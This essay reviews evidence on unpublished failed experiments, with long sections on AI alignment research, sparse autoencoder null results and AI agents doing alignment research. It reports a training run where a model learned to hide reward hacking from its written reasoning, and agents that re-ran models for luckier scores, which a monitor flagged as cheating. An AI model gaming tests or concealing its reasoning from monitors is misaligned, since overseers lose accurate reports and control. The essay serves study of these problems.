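| Registries with space for results | Nobody knows the study exists | Plans are visible, but few researchers add results |
| Journals for null results | Fear of rejection | Little sign of an effect |
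| Payment for disclosure | Commercial secrecy | Theory only |

Registered reports and reminders could swap places at the top of the ranking. Reminders had the better test, because recipients were randomly assigned different forms, but they uncovered few results that weren't already public. Registered reports come first because the difference between them and ordinary papers is too large to be explained entirely by the choice of research question.

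All of this evidence concerns whether failed experiments become public, and nobody has yet shown that any of these remedies reduces repeated work. The closest result is that fewer patent claims were blocked after American applications became public sooner, but that concerned inventions that worked. A published failure saves work only if the next team looks for it, finds it and changes its plans, and studies of these remedies have generally not measured what happens after publication.

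## Do unpublished failures waste effort in AI alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. They publish much of their work in blog posts and on forums, where they can report failures without an editor's permission, so the field's file drawer problem might be smaller than psychology's. But like other researchers, they are short of time to write up failures, and some work for companies that keep results secret.

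The best way to find out how often alignment experiments go unpublished would be to take a list of what researchers planned to test and look for each result years later, as Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues did in economics. Alignment funders publish their grants, and fellowship programmes publish the names of their fellows, so a study could start from those lists. In 2021, Nuño Sempere did something similar with 23 grants made in 2018 and 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports a good deal of alignment research. For about a quarter of them, Sempere found too little information to say how the work had gone. Not all of the grants paid for alignment experiments, and some of the work he couldn't assess may still have gone well, so this only hints that failed alignment experiments go unpublished.

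### Clues from machine learning

Most alignment experiments use machine learning methods, and there is better evidence about one area of that field. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow with trained models. Such a model is useful only if it is faster than ordinary numerical methods at the same accuracy. Of 76 papers that reported beating an ordinary method, 60 had compared their model with a weak one.

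A trained model that takes one second looks like a success if the paper compares it with a numerical method that takes 100. If a better numerical method takes half a second, the experiment failed, but neither the researcher nor the reader knows it. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that negative results were going unreported. Weak baselines probably make the file drawer problem look smaller than it is, because some failures are published as successes.

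Their review covers papers that are several years old, on a subject far from alignment. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) complain more generally that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but they do not measure this. They list some exceptions and mention a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, that ran a challenge for papers debunking common beliefs. NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021 also tried preregistration, but such initiatives drew few submissions compared with the main conference.

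The effect of unpublished failures is harder to guess in alignment than in fluid dynamics, because alignment experiments look for two different kinds of result. Some test a remedy, and if the failures went unpublished, safety methods would look better than they are. Others try to show that a model can deceive its users or resist being shut down. These experiments fail when the model behaves well, and they may then go unreported, which would make models look more dangerous than they are. A single estimate of publication bias in alignment could average the two effects and come out near zero.

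### What 80 papers leave out

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the human feedback that companies use to train models, and 19 were about *interpretability*, which means working out what a model's internal calculations mean. Only one was about deliberately building misbehaving models to study them, and none was about safely getting useful work out of a model that might be working against its developer.

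An empty category could mean that nobody at the companies had tried, or that several people had tried and failed. Delaney and colleagues say that leaving out unpublished work may be a significant limitation of their method. They give several reasons why a company might not publish its safety work. A technique that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, so publishing it may help competitors. Sharing it with foreign governments may raise security concerns. And some researchers don't want to write a paper, which is the reason psychologists and economists also give.

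The map was partly for governments and charities, which Delaney and colleagues warn might waste money duplicating what companies are doing. To avoid that, a funder would have to know about the companies' failures as well as their papers. Even the papers are easy to miss, and the first version of the map left out some relevant ones because of a bug in the search code.

### Failures that companies have published

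Companies publish some of their failures. In October 2026, Google described one that happened by accident. Developers train many models by rewarding high scores on tasks, and a model can learn to get a high score through a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests that check its code. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can often spot reward hacking by reading it.

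In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, and it taught the model to mention shortcuts less often but not to take fewer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

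*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned in March 2025 that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" can teach it to hide them. Google's run repeated this known result, but it doesn't count as wasteful duplication, because it came from a mistake in the set-up and nobody at Google had decided to do the experiment. OpenAI's paper could not have prevented that mistake, but it could help people recognise what had happened.

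Google put these figures in a subsection of a long safety report about one product. Someone planning a similar experiment might never look there, so Cheng's short forum post probably made the figures easier to find. In economics, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that many "missing" results were public but buried in this way.

Anthropic disclosed a broader disappointment in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The disclosure is useful because few people outside the companies that train such models can run the same experiments. It alerts researchers to a general problem, but to drop a planned experiment they would need to know which kind of training had failed, on which model,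 and how far the test situations differed from the training ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best test case for whether alignment researchers repeat each other's failures is the *sparse autoencoder*. This tool splits a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. It was one of the most popular tools in interpretability from 2023, but in early 2025 three groups reported within two months of each other that it performed no better than much simpler methods, or worse.

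A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, its *activations*. In Gemma 2 9B, a small model whose workings Google has made public, the main list at each stage has 3,584 numbers. Researchers couldn't read these directly, because one number seemed to take part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder translates the list into a much longer one, often with 16,000 entries or more, of which nearly all are zero at any moment. In the basic version, with *x* for the original list, the translation is

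f = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W and b are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A second step tries to rebuild the original from the translation:

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make the following as small as possible:

(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the weight of the second. Researchers hope that each entry, called a *feature*, will then stand for one idea. In a May 2024 demonstration, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When researchers turned the feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every response.

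Safety researchers hoped to find a feature for deception or harmful intent that they could monitor to catch bad behaviour or turn down to prevent it. This work received substantial resources. In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of sparse autoencoders, and reported that making it took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B.

### Three negative results

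In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a set of tests that uses the smaller Gemma 2 models. One test was to detect whether a text involves a given concept, for 500 concepts. The simple baseline takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and checks how far a new text's activations point in the resulting direction. Given one text with the concept and one without, the baseline scored the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time. The autoencoders did so about 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

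AxBench also tested steering, which means getting the model to bring a concept into its answers while still writing fluently and doing what the user asked. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while turning up the autoencoder's feature scored less than 0.2.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (February 2025) tried to give the tool a fairer chance. They collected 113 data sets in which the task was to sort texts into two groups using the model's activations. Ordinary classifiers do this well when they have plenty of clean examples, so the team looked at four harder situations: few examples, very unequal groups, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training ones. They tested whether adding autoencoders would help a researcher who already had standard methods, such as logistic regression applied directly to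 the activations. They found no consistent benefit in any of the four situations. Autoencoders seemed to help with some other tasks, such as spotting bad data, but the team then found simple methods that worked about as well.

The third result came in March 2025 from the Google DeepMind interpretability team that had built Gemma Scope. Lewis Smith and colleagues tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with tricks absent from the detector's training data. A *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of activations, was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. Detectors built from a handful of autoencoder features worked adequately on familiar requests but did clearly worse on new ones. Training new autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team announced that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders.

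### Was it wasteful duplication?

The January paper and the March post came out less than two months apart. All three projects must have been well under way before the first was public, so even prompt publication would have come too late to stop the others.

The second and third groups also knew about each other. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, of the DeepMind team, co-authored Kantamneni's paper. Any repetition between the two projects was replication, since the people involved knew what the others were doing and chose different tasks.

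Testing different tasks made the repetition more informative. A single failure at detecting concepts could have come from an unlucky choice of concepts, but failures at steering, sorting 113 kinds of text and catching harmful requests are much harder to explain that way. However, all three groups relied heavily on Gemma Scope, so a flaw in that collection could have spoiled all three sets of results. DeepMind's newly trained autoencoders reduce this concern somewhat, since they performed better but still not well enough.

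So these three projects look like useful replication. Any waste would be in work that other people did in 2024 without knowing what others had already found. There was a public warning in September 2024, when Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger reported that four sets of autoencoders for GPT-2 small had trouble matching even the model's own neurons at separating one kind of fact about a city from another. But GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by later standards, so an enthusiast could reasonably carry on. Nobody outside the companies can say how many disappointing results went unpublished before then.

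The size of the loss depends on how many researchers would have changed course and how much sooner. As a guess, suppose that 40 researchers were trying to put autoencoders to practical use, and that hearing of the failures three months earlier would have moved a quarter of them to something else. That would have saved 30 months of work. Most of that work would not strictly have been repetition, because people who build a new version of a tool are not rerunning somebody's failed test. The same is true of the people who built on the cancer papers that Amgen could not confirm.

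Earlier disclosure might also have done some harm, because part of the failure came from how people were using autoencoders. In May 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported that many features respond to a concept in the text but have little influence on what the model writes. Steering only with features that do influence the output improved results by a factor of two to three. The same gain would raise the average AxBench score to at most about 0.5, still well below the 0.9 for simply asking the model, but somebody who had already accepted that autoencoders can't steer would have missed the improvement.

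The negative results were followed by a change of direction, though other factors also contributed. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that bear directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. Lindsey mostly cited new needs. Anthropic wants ways to look inside models now, as they do more of their thinking without writing it down, and it also has to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved.

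If DeepMind had not published its failed experiment with autoencoders, outsiders would still have had the warnings that other groups published two months earlier. But they would have lost the judgment of the team that built the Gemma Scope autoencoders. A researcher who had spent two years on autoencoders could dismiss AxBench as the work of people who preferred other methods, but could less easily say that about the Gemma Scope team.

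### Why alignment might waste more

Researchers are more likely to repeat each other's work when many of them pursue few ideas. Delaney and colleagues put 50 of their 80 papers into two of 11 categories. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people were improving models' behaviour step by step through further training, compared with 10 to 50 working on making models forget dangerous knowledge. These categories are broad, and two people in the same one may never run the same experiment. But if 60 newcomers each independently picked one idea at random from 200 equally attractive ones, an average of about 15 would pick an idea that somebody else had also picked. If there were only 50 such ideas, the average would be about 42.

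Short fellowships could make this worse. Many people enter the field through programmes that give them a mentor and around ten weeks for a project. A fellow who gets a null result in week eight has two weeks to find a better result or write up the failure, while also applying for jobs. The next fellows read the same papers and may well have the same idea. Mentors can partly prevent this because they remember what last year's fellows tried, but they can only warn the people they talk to.

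A beginner's failed ten-week project may be weak evidence that an idea doesn't work, like any test with low power, so the next person may be right to try again. Knowing what the beginner did would still save that person time on the set-up.

Companies also have unpublished failures that outsiders can't see. In drug development, a firm gains when a rival keeps pursuing a dead end, but this is only partly true of safety research. A company might be glad to see a competitor waste a month on a training method, but it has no obvious reason to want the competitor's model to misbehave, since a serious accident could lead to stricter regulation for every company. The motive for secrecy should be strongest for techniques that also make a model more useful, and Delaney and colleagues point out that safety and usefulness are hard to separate.

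### Why it might waste less

The DeepMind team reported its failure as a "progress update" on a forum. In this format, researchers can describe half-finished experiments without inventing a story to connect them, and they don't need a referee to find the result exciting. It addresses the two most common reasons for not publishing failures, lack of time and fear of rejection, with less effort than any journal could.

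Forum posts are hard to search, but some people have begun searching them on everyone's behalf. For its 2025 review, Arb Research went through the year's Alignment Forum posts, preprints in the field and Twitter, and arranged about 800 links by topic. Arb also keeps track of ideas that did not work out. Its staff spent only about two hours on each topic and used only public material, which excluded Google Docs and chat servers, where people in the field presumably share much of their gossip about failures. They admit that the review mostly captures work that somebody could already write a paper about.

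Many alignment experiments also take little time and computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems ran the experiments, and each attempt at a remedy took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. If a test takes an afternoon, repeating it may be quicker than searching for a report of its failure. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also point out that most AI experiments need no volunteers, so researchers can run them many times and get high statistical power. A null result from such an experiment could be quite informative. But repeating an experiment doesn't show whether its method was well chosen, which is usually the main doubt in this field.

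Building something like Gemma Scope takes a company's computing resources, and only a few companies can experiment on the training of the largest models. Failures in this kind of work are the most worth hearing about, but they are also the most likely to stay inside the company.

### When the model has changed

Unlike failed experiments in chemistry, failed experiments in alignment can go out of date, because newer models behave differently from the ones tested. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A 2025 experiment showing that reading a model's reasoning catches its mistakes is therefore weaker evidence about the models of 2026, and so is a 2025 experiment showing that a method failed.

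The example of five groups testing one idea can put a number on this. One null result there lowered a group's belief from 30% to about 8%, below the 12.5% at which testing pays. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the new model is so different that the old test says nothing about it. The group's belief should then be

(0.6 × 8%) + (0.4 × 30%) ≈ 17%

and it should run the test again. The break-even point is about 20%. If the chance that the old result has expired is higher than one in five, repeating the experiment makes sense even for a group that knows about the failure.

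Some of what looks like waste in alignment is therefore justified rechecking, which even a perfect archive would not remove. Speed also matters more in alignment, because a failure that becomes public after 18 months, which would be quick for economics, may describe a model that hardly anybody uses any more. A report that a method failed loses its value once the model is out of use, but an explanation of why it failed, such as that the penalty also fell on the written reasoning, may be useful for years.

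### Results that are better kept private

In most fields, people usually justify leaving a failure unpublished by saying that nobody needs it. With some safety results, the worry is instead that people could misuse them. Suppose a company tests a filter meant to block requests for help with weapons, and finds that a certain way of rephrasing the request gets past it. Publishing the result would warn other companies with similar filters, but it would also show people who want weapons how to get past them.

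The danger of publishing varies widely by subject. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively harmless to publish, but think some work on resisting attacks is safer to withhold. The sparse autoencoder results were relatively harmless, since learning that a linear probe works better does not help an attacker much. Failed attacks are usually safe to report too. Failed defences are harder to judge, especially when products still rely on them.

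Even then, a company can usually warn other developers privately, fix its own product, and publish later without the exact method. Private warnings are practical because few companies train the most capable models. But the warnings would not reach academics and small charities, who would keep repeating what the companies had already tried.

### A registry for safety experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher proposed that researchers register their plans in a database before running an experiment, and that a journal linked to it promise to publish the result whatever it was, as with registered reports. Others could then see what had already been tried. Scher also thought that AI systems might one day read thousands of small negative results and use them to forecast how new models will behave, which no human has time to do.

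Scher lists more objections than benefits. Failures from careless projects would be worth almost nothing, so somebody would have to review the entries, and the people able to do that probably have better uses for their time. Companies would keep their private work out. Writing up a failure might take more effort than it is worth, especially if the write-up appears somewhere that colleagues don't respect. The registry would also need many researchers to join at once, because one with few entries helps nobody and gives researchers no reason to add more.

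Including dangerous results in the registry would also draw attention to them, but omitting them may leave conspicuous gaps that a newcomer could use to identify sensitive topics. A researcher who registers a plan and never reports back also hints that the result may be sensitive. Scher suspects that the argument about gaps is too broad, because it would count against any clear overview of the field. That seems right, and overviews such as Arb's already exist.

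Scher was also unsure whether a registry would make people's choices more or less varied. It could stop everyone from trying the same bad idea first, but it could also draw everyone toward whatever is already on the list.

Scher ends the proposal by saying that it "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given the costs and the odds of success. Scher preferred two cheaper measures: well-known researchers speaking up for negative results, and small grants for writing them up. In economics, a joint statement by editors seemed to help but offers of money did not, which is more encouraging for the first measure than the second. But those offers went to established academics and concerned trials from years before. A fellow whose stipend is about to end might well write up a failure for another two weeks' pay, and a funder could test that for very little money.

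### The Alignment Journal

Researchers can now submit negative results to the Alignment Journal, a charity-funded project with eight senior editors, which says it would like more of them. It lists as examples impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to make an idea mathematically precise, where the author can explain the failure. The last item is unusual, because theorists have even fewer places than experimenters to report that an approach failed.

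The journal would not accept most failed experiments. It looks for claims that would still matter if any particular model or data set disappeared, and it welcomes experiments that test such claims. It rejects several kinds of paper without review, including benchmarks, reports of findings inside a model that make no formal claim about what those findings can establish, and training techniques that have no principled basis and are judged mainly by performance. A fellow's paper on a new training method that made no difference would fall into the last group. AxBench might count as a refutation or as a benchmark, depending on its framing.

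The journal has a sensible reason for this rule, which keeps out results that next year's models will make obsolete and saves its paid reviewers' time. It also wants each paper to be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The journal suggests preprint servers, or outlets that check only for correctness, for work that might be useful to someone at some time, which describes most informative null results.

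One of the journal's organisers, speaking personally before the launch, gave low priority to accepting papers based on their research plans. The organiser argued that theoretical work suffers less from publication bias than experimental psychology does, and that preregistering it would be like preregistering calculations in mathematics. That is reasonable for the papers the journal wants, but it does little to bring failed experiments into print.

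MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. Its homepage lists four papers under review, none of which reports a failed experiment. Three are theoretical papers about overseeing untrustworthy AI agents, the risks of slightly wrong goals, and whether capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings. The fourth comes closer because it reviews proposed ways of controlling a superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations. For now, an alignment researcher with an ordinary null result will reach more of the right people by posting it on a forum.

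## What changes when AI systems do the research?

AI systems now propose ideas, run experiments and write up results, which could increase or reduce repeated work. They learn from a literature that contains few failures, so they may propose dead ends with too much confidence. But they can also record their own failed attempts, and search other people's, with far less effort than any group of humans could.

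### Has the literature made AI systems too optimistic?

Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems could make the problem worse. Suppose someone asks an AI system for new ways to improve self-control. Many early psychology papers supported *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control runs down with use, but a large preregistered replication in 2016 found little sign of it. A system that retrieves only the early papers may propose a treatment based on ego depletion, and an AI reviewer may approve the proposal because it cites so much support. Later systems may cite the proposal as further evidence.

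A better search would solve the problem in this example because the failure is published and well known, but no search would find a failure that nobody reported.

Chauhan did not test any AI system. The paper's main figure is a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successes minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, the second being the share of 100 studies that replicated in a well-known project, which gives a gap of 56 percentage points. The rougher estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points. Despite the name, these figures reflect how often published successes fail when somebody repeats them, and they do not count unpublished null results. (Chauhan also writes that Amgen reproduced 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies. It was six, or 11%.)

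Chauhan then assumes that AI systems add bias when they retrieve papers, summarise them and judge proposals, and multiplies a factor for each step (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) to get a total amplification of 2.18. Earlier studies suggested these factors, but nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist. For psychology, multiplying by 2.18 turns a gap of 0.56 into 1.22, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Chauhan therefore calls the result an index, and we can't use it to estimate how many more dead ends an AI system would propose.

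Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, predicts that language models overestimate how often experiments succeed. Lee suggests testing this by showing models the plans of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials, without the results, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. Lee has not run this experiment.

The closest test so far provides evidence against this. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol thousands of biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. They also gave the models results from up to 16 other experiments and asked for the probability that each hypothesis was true. The models rated a true hypothesis as more probable than a false one about three quarters of the time. But their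 probabilities were generally too low, and overall no more accurate than answering 50% every time.

This is only weak evidence against Lee, because Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were true. Most drugs presumably don't affect most genes, so low estimates may be sensible outside the test. That probably doesn't fully explain the low estimates, since telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities only modestly and made their rankings worse. The models were also shown relevant results, unlike a system that has read only published successes.

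All the models Igoe and colleagues tested also changed their estimates too much in response to new results. An AI system that reads about one failure might therefore drop a good idea too soon, as people do when they misread a weak null result.

### When searching costs less than repeating

Lee argues that researchers were once right to share only what worked, because finding somebody's failed experiment took more effort than repeating it. Lee thinks finding one now takes less effort than repeating it, because language models can search and compare records so quickly.

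The example of five groups shows when this is true. There, an informative null result saved the next group about 0.34 of the cost of a test. If a search has a one-in-ten chance of finding such a result, it is worth up to

0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034

of the cost of the test. For a test that takes six months, that is about six days. A person could easily spend longer going through appendices, registries and forums, while an AI system might need an hour. For a test that takes 30 minutes, the search is worth only about one minute. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for slow experiments. It leaves out the fact that AI also makes some experiments cheaper to repeat.

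Faster search helps only if somebody has recorded the failure. An AI search might have found the buried economics results that Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues missed, but not the null results that TESS researchers never wrote up. AI systems could help by drafting reports. Lee acknowledges that a system nobody uses "solves nothing", but does not address how to get researchers to publish the reports.

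Lee does not want researchers to publish every failure, because many careless reports could be worse than none. Lee would label each failure as a faulty method (Type A), a sound experiment that found no effect (Type B), or unclear (Type C). A sound experiment is almost always worth reporting, but a faulty one is worth reporting only if other people are likely to make the same mistake. Lee predicts that labelled failures would improve models' forecasts more than unlabelled ones, and that showing models only successes would make their forecasts worse than showing them nothing. Lee admits that the paper contains no empirical validation, and that language models may not learn from reading about failures the way senior scientists learn from their own.

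### Do AI systems learn from failed experiments?

Some evidence from chemistry suggests that AI models can benefit from data on failed experiments. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction. It had been trained on about 396,000 reactions from American patents, which mostly record successes. To improve it on one family of reactions, they trained a classifier to tell successful reactions from failed ones, then rewarded the model when the classifier rated its predictions as likely to be right.

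They compared this method with ordinary training, which uses only the successes.

| Successes available | Ordinary training | Training that also used 748 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 54.9% correct | 58.6% correct |
| 220 | 68.5% correct | 63.2% correct |

The failures helped when successes were scarce. But the 748 failures added only 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, while 198 more successes added 13.6 under ordinary training, about 14 times as much per reaction on average. The failures were also artificial, since software made them by moving one atom in the correct product to the wrong place. With real laboratory data, training on failures raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the reactions that Toniato and colleagues used to choose their settings, but only from 42.7% to 44.1% in the final test.

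Igoe and colleagues also trained a smaller open model on 96,000 hypotheses with known outcomes, about half of them false. It ranked hypotheses better than the two frontier models did, and its probabilities were much more accurate. When they used its estimates to calculate which experiment to run first, that experiment gave about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model's choice. When they asked the trained model to choose directly, it did no better than the others. They did not train a version on true hypotheses alone, so their results don't show whether including the false ones caused the improvement.

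### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception, reward hacking and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, wrote a short paper describing a training method, got an AI monitor's approval for the code and trained a small model. It then posted the score where the other agents could see it, and started again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods.

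For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans.

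Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents could also learn from every earlier failure in their run, while the humans had only the published literature, which often omits failed experiments. This difference may account for some of the agents' advantage.

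### Did the agents repeat each other's failures?

The agents could see bad results as well as good ones. Each paper was final before training began, so an agent could not change its description of the method after seeing the score. The score and the code then went to a shared forum. This amounts to a registry that has a result for every tested plan, which economists have not achieved with theirs.

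In one test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, and the agents' best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. This suggests that sharing helped, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than 6.2 percentage points.

Even with sharing, the agents came up with similar ideas. In the sycophancy run, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests, Chen and colleagues started the five agents from five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

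An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), had the same problem. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. They shared a forum, but without assigned directions they soon converged on a few approaches. They made faster progress when each started from a different direction. Anthropic says the different starting points were meant to prevent "near-identical ideas". Scher had worried that a registry might draw human researchers toward whatever it already listed, and a leaderboard may have the same effect on agents.

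Trying variations on a promising method is not the same as repeating a failure, but the agents also did some plain repetition. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a luckier score. The agents knew the earlier result, so this was not wasteful duplication, but they were doing on purpose what Sterling feared researchers would do unknowingly. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as the best. They do not say how many of the other methods were near copies of earlier failures.

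### Does duplication matter when experiments are cheap?

Running one of these agents costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the computing for the experiments. If an outside group repeated such a search because it didn't know the first had failed, it would spend about as much on the agents as on six hours of a human researcher's time.

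People will run more experiments as the cost of each one falls. If experiments become 100 times cheaper and researchers run 100 times as many, the same rate of duplication wastes just as much money. Some AI-run research is also expensive. In two larger searches, Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents eight powerful chips each for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours per search. In one search, the agents submitted 112 more models after finding the best one. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment problems to need many long runs.

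Duplication could become more of a problem in laboratory science. An AI system can suggest an experiment in a minute, but the experiment may take months to carry out. If many laboratories ask the same model what to try next, they may get similar suggestions, and each would still have to pay for months of work.

### A new kind of drawer

Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks and published statistics on all 1,601 methods, but their article does not mention releasing all the agents' papers and scores. Wen and colleagues likewise released their code, data and baselines. If the full records stay private, other researchers cannot look up most of the individual failures, even though the overall pattern is public. Such records can be published, as Igoe and colleagues did when they released the logs of all their training runs and every tested model's individual predictions.

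Unlike the failures in a psychologist's filing cabinet, those in private logs are already written up, with code and scores attached, so lack of time is a much weaker reason for not sharing them. A company's own agents can also search the logs, so the company could avoid repeating its failed experiments while outsiders kept repeating them. When the research has commercial value, that advantage gives the company a reason to keep the logs private.

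Outsiders might not want all the logs. A method that fails after half an hour of training on a small model may have failed because of a bad setting, which would put it in Lee's ambiguous category. More than a thousand such reports could be the flood Lee warns about, at least for human readers. A summary can be more useful. In the sycophancy experiments, agents restricted to training the model on example answers tried at least 150 methods in each of two runs and never closed more than 6.0% of the gap, while unrestricted agents reached 26.4%. This comparison condenses hundreds of disappointing attempts into one warning, although it covers only one small model.

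Readers also need to know how many attempts it took to find a successful method, since 150 attempts at a 5% false-positive rate would almost certainly produce at least one lucky success even if every method were useless. Chen and colleagues reported the number of attempts and checked their chosen methods with tests that the agents had not optimised for. If a company published only its best method, readers could not allow for the failed attempts.
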